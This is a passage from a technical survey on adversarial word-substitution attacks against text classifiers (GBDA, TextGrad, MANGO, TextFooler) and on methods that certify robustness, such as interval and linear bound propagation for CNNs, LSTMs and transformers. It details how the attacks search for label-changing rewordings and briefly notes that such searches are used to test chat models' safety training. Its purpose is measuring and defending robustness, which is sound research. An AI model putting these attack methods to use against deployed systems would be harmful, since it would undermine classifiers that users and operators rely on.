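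Even a text made of real tokens can change when it is written out and tokenised again. For example, the tokens "jui-" and "cy" spell "juicy", which the tokeniser splits into "juic-" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens, and Guo and colleagues measured accuracy after retokenising the text. They also showed that the gradient can come from a model other than the classifier under attack. News texts drawn from probabilities fitted to GPT-2 cut BERT's accuracy to 8.8%, and the attack used only BERT's labels.

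GBDA adjusts a score for every token in the vocabulary at every position, although most attacks need only a few changes. Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *TextGrad*, separated the choice of position from the choice of word. A number zᵢ between 0 and 1 is the probability of changing position i, and the zᵢ may add up to at most k, the number of changes allowed. A language model proposes candidate tokens for each position, and uᵢⱼ is the probability of using candidate j. Each step then works as follows:

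1. Draw 20 texts, changing position i with probability zᵢ and choosing its replacement according to uᵢ.
2. Run the classifier on each text, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to z and u, and average the results.
3. Move z and u a short way downhill, then project them back onto their limits.

For example, if k = 1 and a step leaves z at (0.9, 0.8, 0.1), the projection subtracts 0.35 from each entry and sets negative values to zero, which gives (0.55, 0.45, 0). The classifier only processes real tokens, so each loss is computed on an actual text. The gradient is approximate because it treats the 0s and 1s of the drawn text as if they could change smoothly.

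After 20 steps, the software draws 20 more texts and keeps the most fluent one that changes the classifier's prediction. If none does, it restarts from different values, up to ten times.

### The quantisation gap

The quantisation gap is how much effect an attack loses when the attacker rounds a continuous solution to words. It exists because networks are non-linear. If the loss were linear in the mixture weights π, some single word would always work at least as well as any mixture. But a non-linear classifier might err only between 0.3 and 0.7 on a line with one word at 0 and another at 1. It would then misclassify an equal mixture of the two words but neither word alone. In a long text, dozens of these rounding errors add up.

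*Step by Step Loss Goes Very Far* (Gaiński and Bałazy, 2023) measured the gap and proposed MANGO to reduce it. MANGO starts with the same kind of probabilities and loss as GBDA, but without the random noise. After optimising all positions together, it picks the position whose probabilities are most spread out and shortlists up to five tokens for it. A token ranks highly if it already has a high probability and if moving towards it follows the direction that lowers the loss. MANGO runs the classifier with each shortlisted token, sets the position to the best one, and optimises the remaining positions again to compensate for the change. It repeats this until every position holds a real token.

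The search rounds the least certain position first because rounding it will probably increase the loss the most, and early in the process many other positions can still change to compensate. In a small test on IMDB reviews, this order gave a lower final loss than the reverse.

The table gives the accuracy of BERT classifiers on 1,000 training examples per task after each attack. In the entailment task, the classifier decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The attack may change only one of these two texts. "One-step rounding" is MANGO without the stages.

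| Attack | Uses gradients | News topics | IMDB | Yelp | Entailment, premise | Entailment, hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.6% | 98.2% | 99.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| TextFooler | no | 16.2% | 0.6% | 4.5% | 94.7% | 6.5% |
| BERT-Attack | no | 20.1% | 0.6% | 1.9% | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| BAE | no | 12.6% | 0.2% | 2.8% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| One-step rounding | yes | 43.7% | 30.5% | 35.1% | 31.6% | 8.4% |
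| GBDA | yes | 12.9% | 6.3% | 4.5% | 5.9% | 0.6% |
| MANGO | yes | 2.7% | 0.3% | 8.5% | 2.4% | 0.3% |

Of the three gradient methods, one-step rounding had the lowest loss before rounding and the highest afterwards. The difference between the two losses was smaller for GBDA, but its loss before rounding was higher, presumably because its near-one-hot vectors stay close to single words.

### Do gradients find more than search without them?

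TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE need only the classifier's outputs. They rank the words of a text by their influence on the prediction, then try replacements for the most influential ones. TextFooler takes its replacements from counter-fitted word vectors, while the other two use a BERT-style language model to find words that fit the context.

In the table, searching with gradients does not clearly outperform searching without them. MANGO is well ahead on news topics, but BERT-Attack beats it on Yelp and BAE matches it on IMDB. The searches without gradients stop as soon as the label changes, so they usually change less of the text. Gaiński and Bałazy note this difference themselves.

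*TextGrad* includes a better-controlled comparison, with a greedy search that used the same candidate words but no gradients. Against BERT, TextGrad changed the label of 93.5% of SST sentences and the greedy search 87.8%. On news topics, the figures were 74.5% and 60.4%. Restarts explain part of the lead, but TextGrad still reached 90.3% and 68.9% without them. Removing the repeated sampling as well lowered its rates to 78.3% and 54.2%, below the greedy search. So gradients helped, but only with a good method for converting the result back into words. HotFlip, with similar candidates and the same limit of 25% of the words, changed the label of 56.1% of SST sentences against BERT and 18.4% against ALBERT, a related model, which fits the weakness of long jumps. TextGrad is also slower, taking 3.65 seconds per text against 1.0 to 1.7 for the three query-based attacks in the table above.

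More recent work has not settled the matter. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) used a genetic algorithm that keeps 60 altered versions of a text, recombines the more successful ones and adds new word swaps for up to 20 rounds. In the best case it cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, compared with 27.6% for BAE. It also did better than A2T, which uses gradients to rank the words in a text. However, it changed nearly twice as many words as either and had no limit on similarity or part of speech, so these results don't show that it is a better search method. A2T also doesn't represent gradient methods well because, unlike MANGO and TextGrad, it doesn't use gradients to optimise the replacements.

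Other recent papers mostly leave out gradient methods. *destroR* (2025), on classifiers for Bangla text, describes TextFooler and BAE as the standard baselines for word substitution. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) tests its defence with TextFooler, the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues, and two other searches, none of which use gradients. Convenience is probably the reason, because these attacks work on any classifier and are already implemented in a public software library.

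Most of these results are for BERT and models of similar age. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) ran a gradient-guided token search on IMDB classifiers of increasing size and found that extra compute generally helped the attacker less on larger models. Researchers also use gradient-guided searches to test the safety training of chat models.

### When the new text means something else

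All these success rates count changed labels, but a changed label is an error only if the meaning stayed the same. For *TextGrad*, four people labelled 100 SST sentences that both TextGrad and BAE had altered successfully. On average, they gave the original label to only 43.5% of TextGrad's versions and 39.75% of BAE's, so the classifier's new label matched the readers' label in more than half of these supposed successes. The sample is small, but these rates are far below the 92.3% agreement that Alzantot and colleagues reported for their synonym swaps.

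The published examples have the same problem. In one successful GBDA attack, the premise is that pesticide concentrations should not exceed certain official values, and the hypothesis "There is no assigned value for maximum pesticide concentration in water" contradicts it. GBDA replaced "no" with "varying" and the classifier switched to "entailment", which is arguably correct. MANGO turned an article about bankruptcy reform in Brazil into one about "golf reform" and election laws, and the classifier changed its label from business to world news, as a person might have done.

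The attacks are designed to preserve meaning, but they measure it with embeddings. GBDA's altered news texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 to the originals. The tests of negation and changed facts showed that a text can have a high cosine similarity to the original even when its meaning is reversed, and an attack that searches for changed labels under a cosine limit will tend to find such texts. *TextGrad* also filters out antonyms with a dictionary, but this evidently isn't enough.

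### Training on shifted embeddings

Adversarial training uses the same gradients to improve a classifier. Miyato and colleagues trained directly on shifted embeddings without converting them back into words, so there was no quantisation gap.

A random shift of the same length helped much less. In a space of about 61,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of around 0.004 with the gradient, so almost none of the shift pushes towards a wrong answer.

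Miyato and colleagues also gave a version that needs no labels, so they could train on 50,000 unlabelled IMDB reviews as well. It searches for the shift that most changes the network's own output probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal. With no shift, the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the calculation takes the gradient at a small random shift instead. The error rate fell to 5.91%, compared with 6.21% for the labelled version.

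Training on shifted embeddings does little to defend against changed words. On the letter-by-letter news classifier, Ebrahimi and colleagues found that it reduced their attack's success rate from 98.2% to 87.4%, while training on texts with real letter changes reduced it to 69.3%. The difference was larger for BERT on SST sentences. Accuracy under attack by TextGrad was 6.0% after ordinary training and between 6.5% and 10.2% after four kinds of training on shifted embeddings. Training on sentences altered by TextGrad raised it to 50.6%, and raised accuracy under attack by BAE from 12.5% to 41.1%.

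This defence lowered accuracy on unaltered sentences from 93.1% to 80.4%. Some of that loss may occur because the training examples keep their original labels even when the new words have changed the meaning. Generating strong altered texts can also be extremely slow, so *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) runs projected gradient descent on token embeddings during training, from several starting points.

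### Why a failed search proves nothing

A successful search shows that the classifier isn't robust on that text, provided that the meaning is intact. A failed search shows only that none of the texts it tried changed the prediction. In the table above, TextFooler found no adversarial example for any premise, and the classifier kept its 94.7% accuracy. Someone who had run only TextFooler could have called the classifier robust, but MANGO reduced its accuracy to 2.4%. TextFooler's failure to find any examples probably reflects its settings more than the classifier, but the person running it would not necessarily know that.

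Gradient searches can also miss word changes that would alter a prediction, which makes a model look more robust than it is. Against one BERT model specially trained to resist attacks, GBDA changed the predicted label of 27.7% of SST sentences, while *TextGrad* reports 92.0% for its own attack on the same model.

A gradient can vanish without any gain in robustness. Suppose a two-class network scores the right class 3 higher than the wrong one. Multiplying both final scores by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged, but it raises the lead to 300 and lowers the probability of the wrong class to about 10⁻¹³⁰. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the gradient of −log p, where p is the probability of the right class, also becomes zero. An attack that follows this gradient makes no progress, but an attack on the scores themselves, such as one that uses the margin loss, still works.

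Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper limit on the share of texts that the classifier gets right under every permitted change. A stronger search can lower it, and failed searches, however many, don't make it a guarantee. A guarantee requires a lower limit, which comes from bounding the classifier's output over all permitted changes at once.

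## Proving that listed word substitutions cannot change a prediction

A lower limit on robustness requires an exact statement of which changes count. The usual specification gives each word in a text a list of permitted replacements and lets any number of words change at once. If Sᵢ is the list for position i, including the original word, the permitted rewordings of s are

P(s) = {s′ : s′ᵢ is in Sᵢ for every position i}.

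Adding, deleting and reordering words fall outside this specification.

With six choices for each of 20 words, P(s) contains 6²⁰ texts, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, again too many to test one by one. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, counted a median of 10³¹ permitted versions per IMDB film review and a maximum of 10²⁷¹.

If a classifier adds up a separate score for each word, taking the lowest-scoring word on each list gives the lowest total across all 6²⁰ texts, and this requires only 120 word scores. But a neural network combines words non-linearly, so the most damaging replacement at one position can depend on the words at the others. A verifier therefore calculates limits on the network's output that hold for every combination, without finding the worst one.

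### One box per word

For each position i and each coordinate j, take the smallest and largest values among the embeddings of the listed words:

ℓᵢⱼ = min x(w)ⱼ and uᵢⱼ = max x(w)ⱼ, over all words w in Sᵢ.

These limits define a box that contains the embedding of every word on the list. Any permitted text has one vector in each box, so the boxes together contain the embeddings of all permitted texts. Building the boxes for the 20-word text takes 120 lookups.

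Because of the embedding gap, the region also contains vectors that stand for no text, and these can make a proof fail.

### Passing the limits through the network

Interval bound propagation (IBP), which researchers had already used on image classifiers, starts with bounds on the input and calculates bounds on each layer's output in turn.

A linear layer computes values of the form h = a·x + b. The largest possible h combines the upper limit of each coordinate that has a positive weight with the lower limit of each coordinate that has a negative weight. The smallest h does the opposite. If c = (ℓ + u)/2 is the centre of the box and r = (u − ℓ)/2 holds its half-widths, then

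a·c + b − |a|·r ≤ h ≤ a·c + b + |a|·r,

where |a| is the vector of absolute weights.

Most networks follow a linear layer with a simple non-linear function such as ReLU(t) = max(0, t). ReLU never decreases as t increases, so if its input lies between ℓ and u, its output lies between max(0, ℓ) and max(0, u).

For example, suppose a text consists of the single word "good" and the list contains "good" and "great". With the toy embeddings (0.9, 0.2) and (1.0, 0.4), x₁ runs from 0.9 to 1.0 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.4. A small network computes

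h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1), h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ + 0.6), score = h₁ − 2h₂,

and classifies the text as positive if the score is above zero. The limits are:

- For h₁, from 2(0.9) − 0.4 − 1 = 0.4 to 2(1.0) − 0.2 − 1 = 0.8. ReLU leaves both unchanged.
- For h₂, from −1.0 + 0.2 + 0.6 = −0.2 to −0.9 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 0.1. ReLU turns these into 0 and 0.1.
- For the score, from 0.4 − 2(0.1) = 0.2 to 0.8 − 2(0) = 0.8.

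The lower limit is above zero, so neither word can produce a negative label. Both words score 0.6, so the limits are wider than necessary, but they are tight enough for this proof. With more than two classes, the proof requires the lower limit for the correct class to exceed the upper limit for every other class.

Jia and colleagues added rules for bounding operations common in networks for text. The smallest and largest possible products of two bounded numbers are among the four products of their limits. The upper limit on a word's softmax weight is calculated from the highest score for that word and the lowest scores for all the others. If two words each have a score between 0 and 1, each weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. The real weights add up to 1, but the separate limits allow both to be 0.73 at once, and the limits calculated for later layers have to cover that impossible case.

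### When a robust classifier fails the proof

Suppose a list contains two words with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the classifier computes x₁ + x₂ and predicts "positive" if the sum is above 0.5. Both words score 1, so swapping them cannot change the prediction. The smallest box around the two embeddings runs from 0 to 1 in each coordinate, so IBP bounds the score between 0 and 2. The proof fails because the lower bound is below 0.5, even though it comes from the corner (0, 0), which is not the embedding of either word.

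The convex hull of the two embeddings is the line segment between them, and every point on it scores 1, so a verifier that used the hull would succeed. A linear function takes its extreme values over a hull at the original points, so a verifier can pass each listed word through the first linear layer separately and take the smallest and largest results. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) uses this method for the first layer and ordinary boxes for later layers.

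Jia and colleagues changed the embeddings instead. They started with fixed 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, passed each word's vector through an extra trained layer, and built the boxes around the results. In the example, a layer that computed x₁ + x₂ would send both words to the same number and shrink the box to a point. Without the extra layer, or with boxes built before it, they couldn't train a convolutional network to more than 52.2% certified accuracy on their development reviews. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. The certificate therefore depends heavily on how the embeddings are arranged, even when the lists stay the same.

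Each layer makes the intervals looser, which limits IBP to fairly shallow networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with depth. The next section covers tighter methods for transformers.

### Training for the proof

An ordinary network usually fails the proof even if it has few layers. Jia and colleagues therefore trained networks to have tight limits. If L is the usual loss on a review and U is the upper limit that IBP gives for the loss over all permitted versions, training minimises

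(1 − κ)L + κU,

where κ sets the balance. U comes from additions, multiplications and similar steps, so gradient descent can reduce it like any other loss. The boxes start at zero size and grow to full size during training. Using full-size boxes from the beginning cost 5 points of certified accuracy.

Jia and colleagues took their lists from the attack by Alzantot and colleagues. Each word could change to one of its eight nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors, within a distance limit, unless a language model assigned the result a much lower probability. The original attack recalculated the neighbours after every change, so it could replace the same word several times and end up far from its original meaning. Jia and colleagues fixed each list using the original text, which also made P(s) easier to define. They dropped the language model check during training, so the network had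 to handle more substitutions than the test allowed.

The experiments used three kinds of network and 1,000 IMDB reviews. The bag-of-words network averages the word vectors, the convolutional network (CNN) applies the same filters to each short run of words, and the LSTM reads one word at a time and carries a state forward. The table gives accuracy under the genetic attack, which is an upper bound on the true share of robust reviews, and certified accuracy, which is a lower bound.

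| Network | Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| CNN | Random substitutions added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| CNN | IBP | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Bag of words | IBP | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| LSTM | IBP | 64.7% | 63.0% |

For the CNN with IBP training, the true share lies between 74.2% and 75.0%, so even a perfect attack could not push accuracy below 74.2%. Computing the 1,000 certificates took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours. The LSTM does worst, probably because it takes one step per word in the review and the slack builds up with each step.

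The results on entailment were similar. When only the hypothesis could change, the bag-of-words network had 72.7% certified accuracy and 75.0% accuracy under attack.

Compared with ordinary training, IBP training lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 81% for the CNN and from 83% to 79% for the entailment network. The IBP-trained CNN reached only 86% on its own training reviews, and making it deeper or wider didn't help. Jia and colleagues suggest that the substitutions may add a lot of noise, or that better optimisation or tighter limits may be needed.

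### Limiting the number of changes

Giving every word its own box allows the whole text to change at once. Huang and colleagues considered a narrower specification that allows at most δ changes, each replacing a word with a synonym or a letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard. They took synonyms from PPDB, a database of paraphrases, and required each to be the same part of speech as the original word.

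To describe this set, let x₀ be the embedding of the original text, and let p₁, …, p_M be the embeddings of the M texts with exactly one change. Their region is the convex hull of x₀ and the points

zₘ = x₀ + δ(pₘ − x₀).

For δ = 2, a text with changes 1 and 2 has the embedding x₀ + (p₁ − x₀) + (p₂ − x₀), which is the midpoint of z₁ and z₂. A text with only change 1 is the midpoint of x₀ and z₁. The same averaging works for any δ, so the hull contains every permitted text, and M + 1 points are enough to describe the hull regardless of the number of combinations. The corners zᵢ lie beyond the real words, which adds a new source of slack.

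When few enough changes were allowed, Huang and colleagues could also test every permitted text. The table compares this exhaustive check with the HotFlip attack for small CNNs trained in three ways. "Adversarial" training adds texts that HotFlip finds to the training data. Each text can have at most three changes if it is an SST film sentence and two if it is a news article.

| Task | Training | Unaltered text | Under HotFlip | All permitted texts |
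|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, words | Ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| SST, words | Adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| SST, words | IBP | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| SST, letters | Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| SST, letters | Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| SST, letters | IBP | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| News, letters | Ordinary | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| News, letters | Adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
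| News, letters | IBP | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

On SST with letter substitutions, adversarial training looks almost as good as IBP training when tested only with HotFlip, but an exhaustive check lowers its accuracy from 74.9% to 25.8%. For example, HotFlip failed to break the sentence "you've seen them a million times", even though replacing "seen" with "sern" flipped the prediction from negative to positive.

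The case for IBP training is much weaker for word changes than for letter changes. With word changes, it raised the exhaustively checked accuracy by only 1.9 points over adversarial training and lowered accuracy on unaltered sentences by 3.3 points. No SST sentence had more than 5,136 permitted versions with up to three word changes, so a user could test them all. With letter changes, a sentence could have as many as 1,436,026 versions, while IBP needs only two passes through the network per sentence. On the IBP-trained letter network, IBP verified about as many sentences as the exhaustive check.

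Replacing GloVe vectors with counter-fitted ones, which place synonyms closer together, increased the number of examples that IBP could verify by up to 33.2%, but slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered text. Wang and colleagues (2023) went further by training the word vectors with a constraint that makes the boxes smaller.

### Deletions and other edits

A substitution keeps every other word in its place, but deleting the third word moves all later words forward by one, so a fixed list for each position no longer describes the result. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, by Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), introduced ARC, a method that handles sets of string edits the user defines with a small program.

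An LSTM processes words in order, so two altered texts that begin with the same words produce the same state after those words. ARC computes that state only once. For a 20-word text with at most one deletion, processing the original and its 20 shortened versions separately takes 400 steps. Reusing the states for shared prefixes reduces this to 210.

One can reduce the number of steps further by putting a box around all the states the network could be in after a given word with one deletion already made, and passing the box forward. The example then needs only 39 steps, though the box adds slack as before. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* describes ARC as effective only for up to two word substitutions, with much worse results beyond that. This assessment comes from a competing paper, but one would expect results to worsen as boxes have to cover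 more states.

### Bounding the slope

IBP calculates new limits for every text. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* instead limits how steeply the network's outputs can change anywhere. Let F be the function that a network or layer computes. A growth bound matrix M for F has entries that satisfy

|∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ| ≤ Mᵢⱼ for every permitted input x.

If a substitution changes the input by δ, the mean value theorem gives

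|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ|.

For example, if a row of M is (0.5, 0.2) and δ = (0.1, −0.3), the output can change by at most 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11. Using the largest change that any listed word makes in each coordinate gives a bound for the whole list. If the outputs are class scores, the prediction can't change as long as the correct class's score exceeds each other class's score by more than the sum of the two classes' bounds.

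Training adds the sum of the entries of M to the loss, which makes the network less sensitive to all changes, listed or not. For a CNN on IMDB, the sum fell from 10,475 to 4,010. Training was also much faster than with IBP. One pass over the data took 25 seconds instead of 4 minutes 53 seconds for a bidirectional LSTM.

For that LSTM, however, the calculation covers only the last step in each direction. Earlier words affect the last step through the state passed to it, and the matrix for the last step doesn't limit how much that state can change. A proof for the whole text would also need limits on all the earlier steps.

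Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, added a second-order term. The smooth growth bound tensor T limits curvature, meaning how quickly the slopes themselves change:

|∂²Fᵢ/∂xⱼ∂xₖ| ≤ Tᵢⱼₖ for every permitted input x.

The new inequality is

|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|.

Training penalises the entries of both M and T. Bouri and colleagues argue that this helps against combinations of substitutions, because the second term includes the interactions between coordinates.

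They also describe the guarantees as tighter, but the inequality doesn't support this for a given network. The second term is never negative, so adding it to the first cannot tighten the limit. For example, F(x) = tanh(x), a common smooth function in networks, has a maximum slope of 1 and a maximum curvature of about 0.77. If x increases from 2 to 2.1, the first-order limit on the change in F is 0.1 and the second-order limit is 0.1 + ½(0.77)(0.01) = 0.104, while F actually changes by 0.006.

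A curvature term would be useful alongside the actual slope at x, which is only 0.07 here, and the two together would give a limit of 0.011. But the published inequality uses M, the largest slope over all inputs, which already accounts for any effect of curvature. Any benefit of S-GBT must therefore come from how the curvature penalty changes the network during training, which has to be tested by experiment.

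### What the 90.7% measures

Bouri and colleagues report 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions and answers in ten topics, which is 23.4 points higher than with growth bound matrices alone. This figure is the CNN's accuracy under PSO, a heuristic search for damaging substitutions, rather than a certified accuracy in the sense used for Jia and colleagues' results. They do not report the share of texts for which the inequality proves that the prediction cannot change.

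The 90.7% also covers only texts that the network classified correctly before the attack. Bouri and colleagues drew 1,000 such texts at random. The network classified 63.3% of the full, unaltered test set correctly, so it got about 0.907 × 63.3% = 57% of all texts right both before and under the attack.

This makes the comparison with growth bound matrices uncertain. The 67.3% for that method also appears in the earlier paper, which describes a random sample of test texts and doesn't say it was limited to correctly classified ones. If 67.3% is a share of all texts, the older method did better than S-GBT's 57%. If it is a share of correctly classified texts, S-GBT did better, because the older method's network had 72.8% accuracy on unaltered text, which makes its 67.3% about 49% of all texts. The 23.4-point lead holds only in the second case, and even then it leaves out the 9.5 points of ordinary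 accuracy that S-GBT lost.

The attacks' substitution sets don't match the stated specification either. It allows each word to be replaced by any of its eight nearest neighbours in GloVe space that lie within a distance of 0.5. PSO takes its replacements from HowNet, a dictionary that breaks word meanings down into basic components. Of the other two attacks in the study, one uses the dictionary WordNet and the other uses counter-fitted vectors. So the attacks may have tried words that the specification excludes and skipped words that it includes. Plain GloVe neighbours are also a poor choice of synonyms, since antonyms often have similar vectors.

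The 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" that the earlier paper reports on IMDB also measures accuracy under PSO. Penalising slopes may well make classifiers harder to attack, but neither headline figure can be compared with the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues proved.

### What is on the list

These proofs hold only for the listed substitutions. In the vocabulary of 50,000 words that Jia and colleagues used, 24,389 words had no neighbours, so their lists contained only the word itself. A certificate for a text doesn't cover replacing any of those words. It also doesn't cover replacing "bad" with "not good", or adding "really", because these change the number of words.

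*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* points out that attackers and ordinary users can choose words from outside the lists. Its results suggest that some of the robustness carries over to such words, although no proof covers them. On IMDB, an IBP-trained CNN was 75.9% to 76.0% accurate under three attacks that each took words from a different source, compared with 81.7% on unaltered reviews.

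A list can also contain words that don't belong. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, replacing "loudly" with "aloud" in "fails loudly in execution" changes the classifier's prediction from negative to positive. The exhaustive check counts this as an error, though the new sentence is hardly natural English. Replacements that are each acceptable alone can also change the text's meaning when combined. Alzantot and colleagues had volunteers judge reviews altered by their search, which are a small selection from the 10³¹ versions of a typical review.

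Jia and colleagues considered giving all linked synonyms the same embedding, which would make any classifier robust to the substitutions. But they found that following the links from list to list put 19,122 words into a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Each link joins two words that are close in meaning, but a chain of links can connect words with opposite meanings.

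These chains also limit how accurate a robust classifier can be. Any classifier that labels the one-word review "good" positive and the one-word review "bad" negative must change its prediction somewhere along the chain between them, so it can't be robust on every word in the chain. Longer reviews usually contain other evidence, but the same conflict may explain part of the accuracy that IBP training loses.

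If a list of substitutes for "good" included "bad", a valid proof for the review "good acting" would guarantee the wrong label for "bad acting", as with the Vicuna rephrasing. The proof would still count as a success when measuring certified accuracy.

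## Certifying transformers by tighter bounds or random sampling

The smaller version of BERT has 12 transformer layers, too many for interval bound propagation. Some verifiers instead use bounds that record how values vary together. Randomised smoothing takes a vote over the model's predictions on many randomly altered copies of the text, without bounding the network.

### Why intervals fail in deep networks

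An interval gives the smallest and largest value of a number, but not which inputs produce them. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and a network computes x − x. The result is always 0, but subtracting the interval [0, 1] from itself gives [−1, 1], because the calculation allows the first x to be 0 while the second is 1.

These errors compound with depth. Suppose one layer computes a = x + y and b = x − y, and the next computes (a + b)/2 and (a − b)/2, which equal x and y. If x and y both range from 0 to 1, then a ranges from 0 to 2 and b from −1 to 1, so the computed interval for each final output is [−0.5, 1.5], twice the true width. After 12 such pairs of layers, the intervals are 4,096 times too wide, even though the network returns its input unchanged.

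Self-attention makes this worse. Every term in an attention score (Qxᵢ)·(Kxⱼ)/√d is a product of two numbers that may both be uncertain, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies an uncertain number by a fixed weight. The softmax turns the scores into uncertain weights, which multiply the uncertain vectors Vxⱼ. From the second layer on, the vectors at all positions are uncertain, even if only one word can change.

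Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, measured the effect on small sentiment classifiers. They let one word's vector move within a ball of radius ε and found the certified radius, the largest ε for which a verifier can prove that the label stays the same. With interval bounds, the average certified radius on Yelp reviews was 0.00031 for a one-layer transformer, 0.00000022 for two layers and 0.0000000007 for three.

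### Linear bounds

One can avoid much of this loss by bounding each value h in the network with linear functions of the input x instead of with fixed numbers:

a·x + b ≤ h ≤ a′·x + b′.

In the example of x − x, each term has x as both its lower and upper bound, so the bounds cancel to 0. The verifier converts these functions to numbers only at the end. For instance, over a ball of radius ε around x̂, the smallest value of a·x + b is a·x̂ + b − ε‖a‖₂.

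Bounding a non-linear step requires one straight line above the curve and another below it. For t between −1 and 1, for example, ReLU(t) lies between the lines 0 and (t + 1)/2. Bounding a product of two uncertain numbers requires planes instead of lines. *POPQORN* (2019), the first general framework of this kind for recurrent networks, needed such planes because an LSTM multiplies uncertain values at every word. It found them by gradient descent, which Shi and colleagues considered too slow for transformers, which contain many such products.

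They derived the planes directly. Suppose x runs from ℓ₁ to u₁ and y from ℓ₂ to u₂. Then x − ℓ₁ and y − ℓ₂ are never negative, so neither is their product. Multiplying out (x − ℓ₁)(y − ℓ₂) ≥ 0 gives the lower bound, and (x − ℓ₁)(u₂ − y) ≥ 0 gives the upper one:

ℓ₂x + ℓ₁y − ℓ₁ℓ₂ ≤ xy ≤ u₂x + ℓ₁y − ℓ₁u₂.

For the softmax, the verifier bounds each exponential above and below with lines, sums these bounds, bounds the reciprocal of the total, and multiplies each exponential by that reciprocal using the same rule. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) later derived tighter bounds for this step and confirmed their benefit on a transformer trained on SST.

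The order of the calculation also affects how tight the bounds are and how long they take to compute. A verifier can work forwards, expressing each layer in terms of the input, or start at the output and substitute backwards through the layers. Going backwards gives tighter bounds because terms that depend on the same intermediate value can cancel before the verifier loosens them, but it is slower in attention, where the verifier must then track every pair of positions. Shi and colleagues went forwards through attention and backwards through everything else. On scaled-down networks for Yelp, this took 26 seconds and gave an average radius of 0.946. Going backwards throughout took 140 seconds for 0.947, and going forwards throughout took 12 seconds for 0.599.

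Shi and colleagues ran their main experiments on transformers with one to three layers, four attention heads and vectors of 256 numbers. They trained these models from scratch and simplified one normalisation step to make the bounds tighter. They did not attempt BERT, which they considered too hard to verify tightly. Each row of the table averages over ten sentences of at most 32 words, with one word's vector allowed to change. The last column gives the distance to the nearest vocabulary word that changes the label, which they found by trying every word.

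| Reviews | Layers | Radius with intervals | Radius with linear bounds | Nearest label-changing word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp | 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp | 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST | 1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST | 2 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST | 3 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 | 0.590 |

The linear bounds are more than a thousand times better at one layer and about 100 million times better at three. They still loosen with depth. On Yelp, the nearest label-changing word is about equally far away in all three networks, but the certified radius shrinks to a seventh, so most of the decline comes from the verifier, not the classifier.

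### Is there another word in the ball?

A certified ball can't contain a word that changes the label, but it might contain a harmless synonym. The last column of the table covers only words that change the label, so it doesn't rule this out. For the deeper networks, it seems unlikely. When Shi and colleagues measured distance by the largest change in any coordinate, the average radius for three layers on Yelp was 0.006. Another word falls inside that ball only if every coordinate is within 0.006 of the original's, while the nearest label-changing word differs by 0.187 in at least one coordinate.

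For a single word, the proof also adds little to the enumeration that produced the last column, because enumeration gives an exact answer for every replacement at that position, near or far.

Bounds become useful when several words can change at once and there are too many combinations to run, but the certified radius is then even smaller. With two words perturbed, the average radius for three layers on Yelp was 0.035, on sentences of at most 16 words. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026), which also looks for the largest certified ε, suggests that such a certificate can relieve concern about any synonym attack within the region. That is correct, but the certificate is reassuring only once someone has measured how far away the synonyms are. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) points out that balls around word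 vectors also leave out insertions, deletions and swaps.

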